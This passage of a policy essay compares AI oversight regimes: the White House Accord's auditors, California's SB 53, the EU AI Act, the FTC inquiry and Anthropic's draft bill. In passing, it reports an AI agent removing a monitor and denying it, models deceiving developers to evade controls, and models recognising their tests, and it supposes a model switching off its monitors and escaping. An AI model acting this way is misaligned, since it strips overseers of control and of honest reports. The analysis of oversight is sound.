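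Banks have used a similar arrangement for years. It is sensible because each layer checks the ones before it, and the auditor can report problems to directors who don't run the project. The arrangement goes further than the earlier voluntary commitments, which concentrated on tests and published frameworks.

The company still chooses the auditor, and the Accord creates no legal duties. Mascellino reports that Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised the terms as an instruction to press ahead, be optimistic and police themselves. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president said at the launch that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them. The signatories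 did accept that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

The Accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met Trump's AI task force. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, they agreed that by 31 December 2026 each company will form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim to" have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

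These dates make it much easier to tell whether a company has hired an auditor than whether the audit is any good. This is partly because the deadline for hiring an auditor falls a month before the deadline for settling the minimum standards the auditor needs to audit against. The companies also write those standards, so a company could set an easy one, meet it, and receive a truthful report that it had passed.

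The auditor's role is also unclear. Under the Accord, the auditor assesses whether the company's controls work. But according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, the White House says the internal team and the external auditor are both there to "monitor model safety". An outside firm that does the monitoring becomes part of the controls, so someone else should judge whether they work.

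Stan points out that the Accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. It also doesn't specify who is qualified to do the work, which models and records they must examine, whether the public will see the results, or what happens to a company that ignores them. A company could hire a friendly firm, give it a narrow question, keep the answer private and still truthfully announce at the end of the year that it had kept its promise. A company that wanted to do better could also comply by giving a demanding auditor full access.

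### Two auditors' objections

Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assessments. In *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), she complains that the Accord calls for independent assessment without defining who may carry it out, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. She gives the example of a firm that helps design a company's safety controls and then reports favourably on them. She also warns that customers may mistake a clean report on a narrow question for approval of the whole system.

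She wants minimum qualifications for assessors, open methods, disclosure of commercial relationships, and independent quality checks on the assessors' work. She adds that an assessment needs both people who understand how models behave and people who know how to examine a company's records, and that having one skill doesn't guarantee having the other. This seems right, because an accounting firm might not notice that a model recognises its tests, and a machine-learning researcher might not think to ask for the list of jobs that ran without monitoring.

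In the commentary *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN makes a commercial argument for similar rules. He argues that a credible market protects both the public and careful auditors, who would otherwise be undercut by competitors. The evidence from Gujarat supports this claim, since the going price there was too low to pay for the measurements.

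Both firms would gain from rules requiring companies to hire accredited auditors like them, so their remedy deserves scrutiny. The evidence from Gujarat suggests that it would not be enough. Auditors there already had qualifications and certificates, yet many filed false reports. Independent quality checks are the closest of Desai's proposals to what worked there. Her other measures would help customers spot a bad audit, but the developer could still choose the auditor and decide whether to rehire it. Audit firm executives have less reason to object to that arrangement, because it is how they get their clients.

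### What California requires

The Accord's signatories already have some legal duties. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any significant change within 30 days. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

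Developers must tell the state's emergency services office about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. A model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring also counts, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so whether it qualified depends mainly on how one reads the deception clause. The October case in which an agent removed a monitor and denied it looks closer to the definition, but someone would still have to judge whether it showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The state publishes only anonymised summaries of the reports.

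The part of SB 53 most relevant to the dispute over control is its ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it. Large developers must also not mislead people about whether they follow their own frameworks. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. Anthropic's public claim that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research was firmer than its private report, but it would probably qualify for the exemption because the company's central estimate was just under double. A company that announced its models were fully contained while its own logs recorded escapes would be much less likely to qualify.

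The Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first prominent allegation of a breach in February 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI rated High for cyber capability. The group said OpenAI's framework required safeguards against such a model misbehaving on its own, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI told Fortune it was confident it had complied. It said its framework's wording was ambiguous, and that the safeguards were meant for models that combined High cyber capability with the ability to act independently for long periods. It believed this model lacked that ability.

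Outsiders can't easily settle this, because the answer depends on what OpenAI meant by its own rules and on autonomy tests that OpenAI ran. Only California's attorney general can bring a case. The disagreement exposes a weakness in laws like SB 53. Companies write the promises that the state then enforces, so a precise promise creates more legal risk than a vague one. Not For Private Gain complains that OpenAI left its promise to halt out of its newer, legally relevant framework, an omission that a cautious lawyer might well recommend.

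The penalties are also small. A violation can cost up to $1 million, an amount Anthropic took in about every 12 minutes, on average, during the first nine months of 2026. A court case could still damage a company's reputation and force it to hand over documents, which would probably deter a company this large more than the fine.

SB 53 does not require an outside audit and gives nobody the power to block a model.

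### The EU, New York and Illinois

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for general-purpose models. They took effect in August 2025, and the Act's timetable gave the European Commission power to enforce them from August 2026. Providers of the most capable models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than $10^{25}$ computing operations.

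A code of practice explains how companies can comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signing is voluntary, but the law still applies to Meta, which must show by other means that it complies. Under the code, a developer normally appoints qualified independent evaluators before releasing one of these models, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no suitable evaluator is available. The developer must also report serious incidents quickly, for example within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and within two days if a model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure.

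The developer still picks the evaluator under the code. But the Act lets the Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and demand access to the model. This is the closest equivalent in force to Gujarat's assigned auditors, because the experts would answer to the regulator. The Commission can then require a company to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. On revenue like Anthropic's for those nine months, 3 per cent would be about $1 billion, roughly a thousand times California's maximum fine for a single violation.

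The Act applies mainly to models that companies put on the European market. It is much less clear what the Commission could do about a model that a developer uses only in its own laboratory in California, which is the situation that most worries critics. A company told to withdraw a model from Europe could also keep using it elsewhere.

New York's RAISE Act does not take effect until 1 January 2027. It resembles SB 53, but developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, a new state office will oversee them, and the maximum fine rises to $3 million for a repeat violation. The legislature's original bill would also have forbidden companies to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version agreed with the governor dropped this prohibition. Illinois added an annual third-party audit requirement, the strongest in the United States so far, which may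 show whether auditors hired by the developers will report unwelcome findings.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The US government doesn't need a new AI law to act against companies that mislead their customers. The Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations. CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) reports that the commission began the investigation that summer. It reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later in October, it also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026). Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change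 how it designs its models.

The investigation matters here mainly because the commission can compel evidence, and its investigators can question a company's employees under oath. Outside evaluators depend on companies to invite them, and Apollo Research needs OpenAI to confirm what an employee tells it before it can publish. An investigation does not mean that either company broke the law.

The commission looks for unfair or deceptive practices. Broadly, a claim is deceptive if it would probably mislead a reasonable customer about something that affects their choice. "Our agents cannot reach the internet during tests" could be checked against the records, but "We take safety seriously" is too vague to prove false. Voluntary promises therefore carry some legal risk once a company advertises them. If a signatory of the Accord falsely told business customers that an independent auditor had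 checked its controls, the commission could pursue the company even though the Accord isn't law.

The commission usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim. It typically seeks an order telling the company how to behave, often for 20 years, and can ask for penalties if the company breaks it. Such orders often require outside assessments, but these can fail. After Facebook settled a privacy case in 2012, it had to hire an independent assessor every two years. Its assessor, the accounting firm PwC, reported in 2017 that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively, although the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had already obtained data on millions of its users. In a second settlement, in 2019, Facebook paid $5 billion and the commission gained the right to approve its assessor.

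An order of that kind could put a more independent auditor inside an AI company. But the commission is better suited to punishing misleading statements than to preventing catastrophes, and a company that openly says its model is dangerous has not deceived anyone about the danger.

### Who could stop a release

Export controls have turned out to be the fastest way to stop an AI model in the United States, although they were meant for something else. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used them to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice. Officials can use this power quickly, but it has few visible rules, so outsiders can't tell what standard a model has to meet,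 and a company out of favour with the government has reason to fear it.

Anthropic's confidential draft of a federal law, which Politico published on 16 October, would replace this with a slower and narrower power. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026), a Bloomberg report, says the government could block a model that imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, adds that the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency or official could suspend a model.

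The draft takes its numbers from California's SB 53, which requires a developer to assess a risk of that size and tell people about it. Under the draft, the government would have to prove both that such a risk existed and that it was imminent before it could stop anything. Suppose an evaluator found that a model could switch off its monitors, and estimated a 5 per cent chance that it would escape and cause a disaster within a year. Many people would want to delay that model, but the department might well lose in court, because a 5 per cent chance over a year is hard to describe as imminent.

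*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) lists further obstacles. The court would decide every question without deferring to the department or the outside evaluators, and it would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who says the draft made him "viscerally angry", objects that it does not tell the court to consider the harm from allowing the release.

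The evaluators in the draft would have the conflict of interest measured in Gujarat. They would register with the Commerce Department, but they could certify themselves, and the developer could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. This condition wouldn't remove the conflict, because a developer could pay the same fee whatever the report said and hire someone else next time. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects auditors to compete by offering the cheapest and least troublesome audits. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have to tell the department within 72 hours. This duty is useful because it would get bad news out of the company, but the evaluator might lose a client by reporting.

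Critics prefer the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. It also relies on outside evaluators, but sets standards and licences for them. Hashim argues that it would make a dangerous model much easier to block. Both proposals would override state laws on frontier AI, such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315, but leave other state laws, such as those on child safety, in place. Anthropic's draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. It would not let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could update the law if AI progress made it obsolete.

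Hashim credits Anthropic with better provisions than FRONTIER's on security, containment failures and AI that automates its own development. A spokesperson defended the draft as containing "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He also suggested that later proposals would address some other complaints.

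The best argument for involving a court is that governments abuse their powers. Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after a dispute over surveillance and weapons, and an official who could block any model on safety grounds could use that power to punish a company for something else. Anthropic has good reason to worry about this. But the draft protects every developer from justified orders as well as unjustified ones. It is better evidence about regulatory capture than Anthropic's earlier support for outside evaluators, because the company was drafting limits on a power that the government had recently used against it, and it made that power very hard to use.

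The outline that Amodei published in November is more ambitious. Three of its five principles, which cover risk assessments, tests and audits, and embedded evaluators, would mainly give people better information. The other two would slow development. One sets speed limits so that AI can't completely take over its own improvement, and the other paces the most advanced work as a whole. Unlike SB 53 or the leaked draft, a speed limit would restrict what a company may do in its own laboratory, before there is any release to block. Its effect would depend on who measured the speed and who could order a company to slow down. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled but gave a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, so a company near a legal limit could easily dispute whether it had exceeded it.

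Under Anthropic's draft, a release goes ahead unless the government wins in court. Many critics want the reverse, a licensing system in which a release waits until a regulator approves it. The developer would then have to supply the evidence, and any delay would hold back the release. Bengio and Russell's position on the burden of proof points towards licensing, and the ban on superintelligence they both support would go further. But licensing would also give a hostile administration more power over companies and delay harmless models as well as dangerous ones.

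| Rule or proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Who picks the outside checker | Who could stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Voluntary, with first deadlines on 31 December | The company | The company |
| California's SB 53 | In force | No outside audit required | Nobody, under this law |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | No outside audit required | Nobody, under this law |
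| EU AI Act | In force, with enforcement powers since August | The company under the code, but the Commission can appoint its own experts | The Commission, within the EU |
| Anthropic's leaked draft | Under revision, not law | The company, from evaluators who certify themselves | A federal court, if the Commerce Department proves an imminent risk |
| FRONTIER Act | Before Congress | Evaluators need a licence | The government, more easily than under Anthropic's draft (Hashim) |
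| Amodei's outline | A proposal | Embedded evaluators, required by law | Depends on who enforces the speed limits |

The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will have to start again. The next Congress could let an agency act quickly while guarding against abuse of that power. The agency could hold back a model for 30 days after an evaluator it had appointed reported a serious danger, but it would have to persuade a court to extend the delay. A mistaken order would delay the company by a month, which it would probably survive, since OpenAI stayed among the leaders after shorter pauses of its own. The agency would still need people able to judge the evidence, and it would have to compete for them with the companies it oversees.
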